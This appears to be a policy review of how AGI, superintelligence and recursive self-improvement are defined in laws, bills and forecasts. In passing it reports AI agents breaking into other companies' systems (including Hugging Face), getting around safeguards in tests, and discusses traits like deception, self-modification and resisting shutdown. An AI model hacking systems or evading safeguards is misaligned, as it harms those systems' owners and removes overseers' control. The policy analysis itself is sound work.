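| Term | What the definition requires | Does the laboratory qualify? |
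|---|---|---|
| AGI | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not shown; AI research is a tiny part of the economy |
| AGI | Matching a well-educated adult in ten domains | Not shown; good code reveals little about hearing or memory |
| AGI | "Competent" level across a general range of tasks | Not shown; the evidence covers one kind of work |
| AGI | Verification by an agreed panel | No, unless the panel says so |
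| RSI | Good's machine, which surpasses people at everything | Not shown |
| RSI | "Easy" sense: AI replaces human AI researchers | Partly |
| RSI | "Hard" sense: a system redesigns itself | No; it helps to build other models |
| RSI | AI designs and develops its own successor | No; people choose the goals |
| RSI | A closed loop that can change its own standard of success | No; people are still in charge of the standard |
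| RSI | Each improver is better than the last | Unknown without a fair comparison |

None of the definitions gives a clear yes, although someone who sees RSI as a continuum could still say that it has begun.

*The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reported that, by Anthropic's own figures, AI led only 26% of the company's research and development in September 2026 but collaborated on 90% of it. People will also disagree about whether AI controls almost all AI development or humans still run most of it, depending on whether they count collaboration or only leadership.

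A small change in how a laboratory works can also determine whether RSI counts as having begun. Suppose an AI already handles every part of building its successor except choosing the research goals, and the laboratory's managers then let it choose those too. By Anthropic's definition, RSI has now begun, although the managers have only given the AI more power and its capabilities are unchanged.

Conversely, the laboratory could triple its speed and still not qualify as RSI if people went on choosing the goals. Anthropic's separate threshold for the pace of progress can catch such a case. The managers could also approve whatever goals the AI suggested without thinking about them. They would still formally choose the goals, but this would give them very little control. To judge how safe the laboratory is, an inspector would need to know whether people understand the goals they approve and can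 stop the work, which the label "RSI" doesn't reveal.

### When the disagreement matters

Definitions have a large effect on forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The two milestones sound similar, but their forecasts are 69 years apart, so anyone who quotes either date as "when experts expect AGI" is choosing a definition, which most readers won't notice.

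Part of the gap may come from the difference between having a capability and using it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

These stages call for different responses. Governments can often wait to see how the economy changes before setting education and employment policy, but they can't safely wait that long to prepare for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

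Sarma and colleagues also conclude that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI under any definition. They say a system could pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion without being generally intelligent. This is the strongest reason not to wait for an agreed definition. A model that finds serious flaws in hospital software is a problem for the hospital, even if the model would score poorly on hearing or long-term memory.

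Conversely, a system could qualify as AGI on an economic definition because it did office work cheaply and well, yet never pursue goals of its own. Its arrival would matter a great deal for jobs and much less for loss of control. Someone who hears that AGI has arrived therefore needs to know which definition the speaker is using before deciding what to worry about.

Some evidence suggests that definitions of AGI affect the advice people give. In 2024, RAND ran wargames in which participants had to recommend policies for a world with AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that the recommendations "varied dramatically" with how participants defined AGI and how much time they thought they had to prepare. The account does not separate these two influences, so it does not show how much the definition mattered by itself. The definition plausibly mattered, since a person who pictures a tireless office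 worker will probably think about unemployment, while a person who pictures an agent with its own goals will think about containment.

An agreed definition would not end the argument about danger. Sarma and colleagues find that definitions explain only some of the disagreement among experts. People with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk even when they use the same definition. (Language models drafted most of the RAND review, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it. It brings together existing research and contains no new experiments.)

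RAND's review suggests some triggers that don't mention AGI. Planners who expect AGI to be far away should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figures are 26% for work that AI leads and 90% for work in which AI collaborates, so whether they meet the second trigger seems to depend on what "substantially automates" means. Defining that phrase is a much smaller job than defining general intelligence, and people could do it by looking at how a laboratory divides its work.

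## How lawmakers define what they want to control

Lawmakers have less room for error than researchers, who can publish a definition of AGI, argue about it and revise it. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to tell what it forbids. Even a clear definition can cover the wrong systems.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom want to ban superintelligent AI. The American bill shows how hard such a ban is to write.

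### What the Sanders-Casar bill calls superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It has not become law. The bill defines superintelligence in two ways and would ban building or deploying a system that meets either definition.

Sanders and Casar's summary for the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts AI systems as superintelligence if they "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify them to do so. This is much broader than the usual meaning of "superintelligence," which is AI that surpasses even AGI, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains. The sponsors' definition would cover a system that only matched people, which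 many researchers would call AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that day that the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the model arguably met the summary's definition of superintelligence.

By the time the sponsors introduced the bill, they had narrowed the definition to exclude systems that only match human performance. It now covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). This is still close to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, so a company that announced AGI in OpenAI's sense would come close to admitting to a crime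 under the bill.

The word "most" also requires someone to count domains. A system that excels at chess, Go and poker is closer to "most" if each game counts as a domain than if all games count as one. A prosecutor and a defense lawyer could therefore agree about everything a system can do and still reach different totals.

The other definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what people fear, and it doesn't require a comparison with human abilities. But nobody can test for this ability directly, because only the catastrophe itself would conclusively prove it. A court would have to infer it from indirect evidence, such as how well the system breaks into computers or resists shutdown.

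An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, defines superintelligence more narrowly. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the definition covers only systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to get around human control. A system that outperformed people at most tasks but could not modify itself would fall outside this definition, though it would be illegal under the Sanders-Casar bill.

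### Traits that come before superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence alone would take effect only once someone had built it, which is too late if nobody can control it. Sanders and Casar therefore also want to ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic," meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and a person could not develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, as Del Schlangen explained in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026.

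The first trait is a system's capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, to hack into computers by getting around restrictions, and to modify its own functions.

The ban's scope depends as much on the acts it prohibits as on the traits it lists. A student who had downloaded a model with a listed trait would possess it, and an investor in the company that made it might be funding it. The ban on deployment also covers use inside the company. The 2025 bill defines "deploy" more narrowly, as releasing a system or providing access to it outside the developer's custody, according to the text on Congress.wiki. That definition would exclude a model that a company used only for its own research, even though automated AI research can happen entirely inside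 one company. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had not been released either.

The Sanders-Casar bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define by computing power. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, Stan reports. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

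People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, explains this as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### Would the bill ban today's models?

Schlangen argues that it would. The term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill, and the sponsors never define it, so the bill has to rely on its list of precursor traits. Schlangen points out that the sponsors have said existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI." By their own description, then, frontier models already have the first trait. It is debatable whether the doubled rate of progress that METR measured at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research,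 but a system that automates research would be illegal either way.

The criticism is mostly right, although it depends on how a court reads "automate." If automating AI research means doing all of it, Anthropic's models would fall well short, since they led only 26% of the company's AI research in September. If it means doing a substantial part, they would probably qualify. The sponsors' remark about existing models favors the second reading. Because the bill concerns a system's *capacity* rather than its use, a hospital that used such a model only to summarize patient records would still be using a banned system.

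The trait of deceiving people could cover even more programs, including any that play poker well, because they have to bluff. A judge would probably not send a poker program's developer to prison, but a criminal law should not rely on judges to make sensible exceptions.

Schlangen adds that people could commit a crime under the bill through recklessness, which means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, as well as through intent. An engineer who suspected that a new model might have a listed trait and trained it anyway could therefore be guilty without meaning to build anything illegal. That standard makes sense when the danger is well defined, as it is for someone who stores explosives in a basement, but it is much harsher when the engineer has to guess what the trait means.

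Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes systems for what they *could* do, before they have done any harm. This objection is less persuasive, because governments ban nerve gas without waiting for someone to release it, and nobody can punish a company after human extinction. But chemists can identify nerve gas, and it has few legitimate uses, whereas a model that speeds up AI research is harder to identify and may be useful for many other things.

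The sponsors answer the charge that they would ban existing systems by arguing that those systems are already dangerous. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, they cite admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems, and complain that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach by its agents in July. Casar says that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck. The sponsors also see the bill as holding all three companies to their earlier statements that they would stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards.

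That last argument supports a pause better than it supports the rest of the bill. The companies promised to stop only until they had adequate safeguards, while the ban on superintelligence is permanent. Still, it is fair to ask why such an important promise should be voluntary, especially since Anthropic has already weakened its own.

The sponsors have not been consistent about how much they want to ban. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. If he and Sanders mean to outlaw today's frontier models, the precursor traits are deliberately broad, and people can debate whether that is wise. But they need to rewrite the traits if they want to outlaw only more powerful models.

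Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of AI companies endorse the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The article also reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach."

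### Banning self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a smaller law. In early November, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI) should be a priority in the next Congress and might win some Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders.

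A skinny bill would drop the new department and most of the other provisions, but it would make the problem of definition worse. The September bill can do without a definition of RSI because it can rely on other terms. The scope of a law that banned only RSI would depend entirely on that definition. Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy, so a law that adopted it would ban nothing that exists. If Congress instead reused the first precursor trait as its definition, the law could ban much of what the leading companies do.

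A narrow definition is also easy to evade. Suppose a law banned AI that develops its successor "without human involvement." A company could hire someone to approve each of the AI's decisions without reading them. It could also divide the research among several models so that no single model did all of it. Gun manufacturers did something similar after Congress banned certain semiautomatic rifles in 1994. The law identified many of the banned rifles partly by features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors, so manufacturers removed those features and kept selling rifles that worked in much the same way.

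In late September, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced plans for a more specific version of the ban, the Human Control Over AI Act (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). It would prohibit models from recursively improving themselves, or from independently altering their "core objectives," their containment or the controls that shut them down. These bans would lift once federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it.

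The part about recursive self-improvement has the same weakness as Casar's proposal unless Khanna defines the term. The part about shutdown controls is much better, because an auditor can check a system's records to see whether a model changed the program that shuts it down, and can interpret the result without a theory of intelligence. The part about "core objectives" is harder to check, because developers train objectives into a model and cannot simply inspect them directly.

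Khanna's criminal penalties are also more specific. They would apply to employees who disable safeguards, shutdown switches, activity logs or containment systems, and to those who *knowingly* deploy an unauthorized system. An employee can usually tell whether she is switching off a log, even if she has no idea whether the model she is training "could lead to" superintelligence.

Lawmakers can also define RSI broadly and limit it without banning it. Amodei has proposed a deal with China that would include a speed limit on RSI. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article from a legal think tank, defines RSI in this context as the use of AI to automate AI development. All the leading companies already do this to some extent, so a ban would stop them all, while a speed limit could allow automation up to a point. Enforcing the limit would require measuring the speed, which Anthropic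 and METR have found hard even at one company that was cooperating.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

While Congress considered banning superintelligence, President Donald Trump began to use the word for AI in general. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake," Roll Call reports. On September 29 he ordered federal agencies, by executive order, to use the term "Super Intelligence." The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

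The order should have little effect in court, because when a law defines a term, judges normally apply that definition and ignore what the word means elsewhere. If Congress banned "artificial superintelligence" and defined it narrowly, a federal office could still buy mail-sorting software and call it Super Intelligence.

The effect on public debate could be greater. Trump means AI as a whole when he says that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," while Sanders uses the same word for a machine that could escape human control. A poll asking whether the government should support superintelligence would be very hard to interpret.

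### Laws that count computing power

Some lawmakers avoid all these terms by regulating models according to how much computing it took to train them, measured in arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate that number before training starts, and auditors can check it against records of which chips ran and for how long.

The estimate is simple. Training takes roughly six operations for each adjustable number in the model and each piece of text it reads. A model with 200 billion adjustable numbers, trained on 15 trillion pieces of text, would need about

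6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is 18 trillion trillion. It is enough to trigger some of the main laws and bills but not others:

| Law or bill | Training operations | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk," so the developer must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
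| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ | The developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents; the largest developers must also publish a safety framework |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US bill, 2025) | More than 10²⁶ | The developer must take part in a federal evaluation program |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill, 2026) | 10²⁵ or more | Development pauses, and the developer later needs a federal charter |

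The model in the example would fall under the European rules, and the Sanders-Casar bill would require its developer to stop work. The model would need almost six times as much computing to fall under the California law.

These numbers are clear, but they measure what went into a model, not what it can do. Lawmakers chose them on the assumption that the most capable models would take the most computing to train. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave evidence against that assumption, writing that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He also wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capability, and that public estimates of the computing behind Claude had typically been too high.

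If Kaplan counts operations as California does, including those for reinforcement learning and later changes, most of the year's Claude models were not "frontier models" under the state's law. Anthropic would still have some duties as a company, because the law imposes them on any developer with even one model above the threshold. But for the models below the threshold, it would not have to publish the report that the law requires for each new frontier model. Kaplan's statement doesn't show whether the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations works any better, since a model below California's threshold of 10²⁶ can still be above the European one. But it shows that outsiders can be wrong about which models a threshold covers, so regulators need the companies' own records.

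A fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, training methods become three times as efficient. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. It would fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years. A developer could then build a model with the same abilities and dangers without triggering the presumption.

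The threshold also becomes too strict as chips get cheaper, because more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations, including some whose models are well behind the frontier. A law that uses this threshold can therefore burden fairly harmless models while failing to cover dangerous ones.

Lawmakers knew that their thresholds would become outdated, and most provided a way to update them. The European Commission can change its threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk, while a company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Under the 2025 Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of advanced AI for Congress to approve, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes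 bills. Leaving the decision to elected lawmakers makes it more accountable, but if efficiency triples every year, then after a two-year delay developers can train an equally capable model with one-ninth of the computing.

Computing power is still useful for deciding which companies a government should look at more closely. It works less well as a test of danger, because better algorithms, new tools or more computing during use can make a model dangerous without increasing the count of training operations.

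### A call for control without the disputed words

More than 20 national leaders and ministers called for control of frontier AI without using numbers or the disputed terms. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), dated September 21, lists signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. A version that the Dutch government published the next day listed 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

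The statement never mentions AGI, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. It says that industry, governments and society "must act now" because of what AI systems have already done, including getting around safeguards during tests and gaining unauthorized access to real systems. The signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask United Nations members to consider an international institution that could check compliance and bring countries together "when capability thresholds are crossed."

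So people can call for urgent action without agreeing on what AGI is. Agreement was easier because the statement is not binding. The signatories did not have to specify which models are "frontier" models or what the capability thresholds would be, as they would in a treaty. They also lack power over most of the leading companies. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

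Even so, the statement offers a better starting point for a law than the word "superintelligence." Evaluators can test whether a model gets around safeguards, and investigators can establish whether it broke into someone's computer. They will disagree about some cases, but they won't first have to decide whether the model is more intelligent than a person.

### Matching the definition to the penalty

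Every definition has drawbacks. A broad one will cover useful systems that already exist, a narrow one will be easy for companies to avoid, and one based on a numerical threshold will be out of date within a few years. How much these flaws matter depends largely on what happens to someone who meets the definition.

Legal definitions need to be more precise when the consequences of being covered are more severe. Lawmakers can use a rough measure, such as training compute, to decide which developers have to test their models and publish reports. They can set the threshold low enough to catch most of the models that matter, because wrongly including a harmless one only wastes some time and money. They need a much more precise definition before they order a company to stop work, and the most precise one before they imprison anyone, because imprisoning someone over a harmless model would be intolerable.

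The Sanders-Casar bill sets the same maximum sentence for violating a pause that depends on a number and for violating a ban on traits that "could lead to" something nobody has built. Khanna's plan is better in this respect, because most of its criminal penalties apply to specific acts, such as disabling a shutdown switch. Those penalties would not stop a company from building something dangerous with every safeguard switched on. The licensing agency would have to prevent that, and it would still have to decide which models are too dangerous to train.

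## Why forecasts of AGI differ by years or decades

The time lawmakers have to get their definitions right depends on when the systems they worry about will exist. Published forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. They also use different methods, expect different obstacles and change their minds at different speeds.

### Different events

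In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave the dates 2047 and 2116 in answer to two almost identical questions. The first was when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second was the same but about every *occupation*.

This is strange because occupations are made up of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain that fully automating labor requires deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says the instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption," so deployment should not have affected the answers. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine a machine doing one task after another than replacing a surgeon.

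Smaller choices about how to ask the question and combine the answers also affect forecasts. Half of the researchers named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone, while the other half gave its probability in 10, 20 and 40 years. Sarma and colleagues report that changes of framing can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each person's few numbers and combining the curves both require judgment. For example, if three researchers answer 2030, 2045 and 2150, the middle answer is 2045 but the average is 2075.

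Newer surveys also ask about narrower events. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, which would be about 28 years before the median estimate.

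The Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts. In the first results, published in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The experts also predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI progress by 2030 had most resembled the survey's "rapid" scenario, and their average prediction was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23% if they expected the panel to disagree about what had happened.

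Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two well-known questions about AGI. Both require a single system to pass several tests:

- **"Weakly general" AI** has to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. It also has to work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice.
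- **"General" AI** has to pass a harder, two-hour Turing test with images and audio, answer expert questions in many fields, and solve programming problems. It also has to control a robot that assembles a model Ferrari.

In the second half of 2026, the median forecasts were September 2027 for the weaker version and November 2030 for the stronger one. Sarma and colleagues think that questions like these produce early dates because a narrow, checkable target is easier to reach than AGI in the broad sense. The stronger test's Ferrari requirement has the opposite effect, because a system that automated every office job in the world would still fail if it could not assemble the car.

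Metaculus also asks forecasters how long superintelligence will take after weakly general AI, and the median answer is 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for general AI. Medians cannot strictly be added, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Even so, few forecasters would argue that superintelligence will arrive before general AI.

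### Different methods

One popular method is to extend a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If a model's time horizon is *H* and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

*H* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Going from 12 hours to 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks, takes four doublings. At METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, that would take 28 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, used newer models to estimate a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would cut the total to 14 months.

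The method assumes that the trend will continue and that some particular task length corresponds to the event being forecast. The AI Futures Project used it to forecast an "automated coder," which is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which task length would be long enough, or whether any finite length would be.

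They also point out that people disagree about the shape of the trend. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for *all* future doublings, however many there are, is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The time horizon would therefore become infinite in a little over three years. If every doubling took four months, the horizon would grow about a thousandfold in the same period. Both curves can fit a few years of noisy data. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one number that controls the curve's shape could move the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

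Forecasts also depend on which kind of task the forecaster extrapolates from. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks for software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and two or three times shorter for tasks chosen at random from AI companies' work. A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then mean about 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on a company's ordinary work.

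Other forecasters estimate the computing power, human labor and AI labor that companies will have for AI research, then use equations to predict the resulting progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, and gave a median date of about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that newer data moves this to around 2030. They also warn that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes to these estimates can move the date by decades.

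Later models include AI's own contribution to research, which requires more assumptions. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 adjustable numbers. METR's simpler model has eight and predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032. A more detailed model can represent more of how research works, but it requires guessing more numbers.

Some forecasters survey people who know the field instead of using equations. They assume that knowing how to build AI helps someone predict when AI will reach a milestone, which is doubtful. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis in which people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked, although the analysis covered a limited set of past predictions.

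Some forecasts reason from how earlier technologies changed work. When Anthropic published data in September on how much of its research Claude was doing, Arvind Narayanan compared AI research with programming. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, he argued, but they ship software only moderately faster and still need people. He expects the same in AI research, because people will keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

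This method assumes that AI research resembles the chosen precedent. Narayanan called the precedent a default expectation, not a guarantee. METR's finding two months later is evidence against applying it to Anthropic, where capability itself is improving faster. But Narayanan's claim was broader. He said that even automating every task in most office jobs would not cause a sudden jump, and one company's research does not settle whether he is right.

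### The latest forecasts

In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts of when two kinds of AI will arrive. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher," good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is a "top-expert-dominating AI," which could automate all white-collar work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

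According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Todd extended the data that Anthropic had published in September and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. He also concluded that the research could plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. The earlier date extends an existing trend, since Claude already led 26% of the work. The later date is less well supported because Anthropic's highest level of automation was still at 0% in September, with no trend to extend, and the last tasks that AI takes over may be the hardest.

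Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has now begun. In January 2026 Amodei predicted AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credited the company for making a prediction at all, but called for a more precise one and described Anthropic's early 2027 prediction as unlikely to come true.

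| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |
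| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Anthropic's research is close to fully automated | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | January 2026 | AI performs at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields | Within one to two years |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | One system passes the "weakly general" tests | September 2027 |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | One system passes the "general" tests, including the model car | November 2030 |
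| METR's simpler model | February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | Around 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | November 2025 | Panelists say that AI in 2030 best matches the "rapid" scenario | 23% of panelists |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Narayanan | September 2026 | Automating every task in most office jobs causes a sudden jump | Not expected; no date given |

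Hardly any two rows describe the same event. Anyone who averaged the dates would get a year that answers no question.

### Different bottlenecks

Forecasters also disagree about what could hold AI back. Sarma and colleagues treat the limits of current methods as arguably the central dispute. People who think larger versions of today's systems will be enough tend to expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Others think AI needs new ideas first, and their forecasts range from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade," and possibly much longer.

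Money could be another bottleneck. *METR Time Horizons* explains why some people in AI companies used to expect AGI either soon or much later, with little in between. Companies have been buying far more chips each year, but continuing this after about 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If AGI has not arrived by then, progress could slow sharply and AGI could take many more years. Two people who agree about nearly everything might therefore forecast 2029 and 2045 (these dates are invented) because one expects the spending to be just enough and the other expects it to fall just short.

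It is also unclear how far benchmark scores carry over to real jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In February, AI failed every task that one of its researchers tried to hand over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the best models scored 65% on a larger collection of tasks. The tasks were different, so the two results do not give a rate of improvement. They are consistent with both early and late forecasts of AGI, since the jump looks fast, but an employer still needs someone to find and fix the errors in work that scores 65%.

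### How fast forecasters change their minds

Some forecasters update within days. METR published its findings about Anthropic on November 5, and the AI Futures Project had published new forecasts by November 10. In August its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later the whole group expected one in 2027. The Metaculus median for general AI was April 2033 in late February, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and it moved nearly two and a half years closer within months. Large surveys take much longer. The 2023 survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, and its 2047 date reflects opinions formed before most of the progress discussed here.

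Forecasters who update quickly risk mistaking noise for a trend. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the earlier rate, so he often chose a number halfway between what the two rates implied. That was reasonable at the time, but the faster trend continued and his forecasts were too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had already scored 94% by September 2026. Cotra (2026) describes a similar mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March she considered that much too conservative.

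Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. METR's central estimate was about twice the earlier rate, and it considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be as fast by November as METR's findings imply.

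Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which were fewer than 4% of the total. In those simulations, the median arrival date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. This is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is sound and its settings were wrong. But if the model itself is wrong, which they consider possible, the remaining simulations may have matched the estimate for the wrong reasons.

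### Forecasts that came too early

Greenblatt has also erred in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, possibly with time horizons of eight hours by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than before, which gave him reason to expect less in 2026, just before progress sped up.

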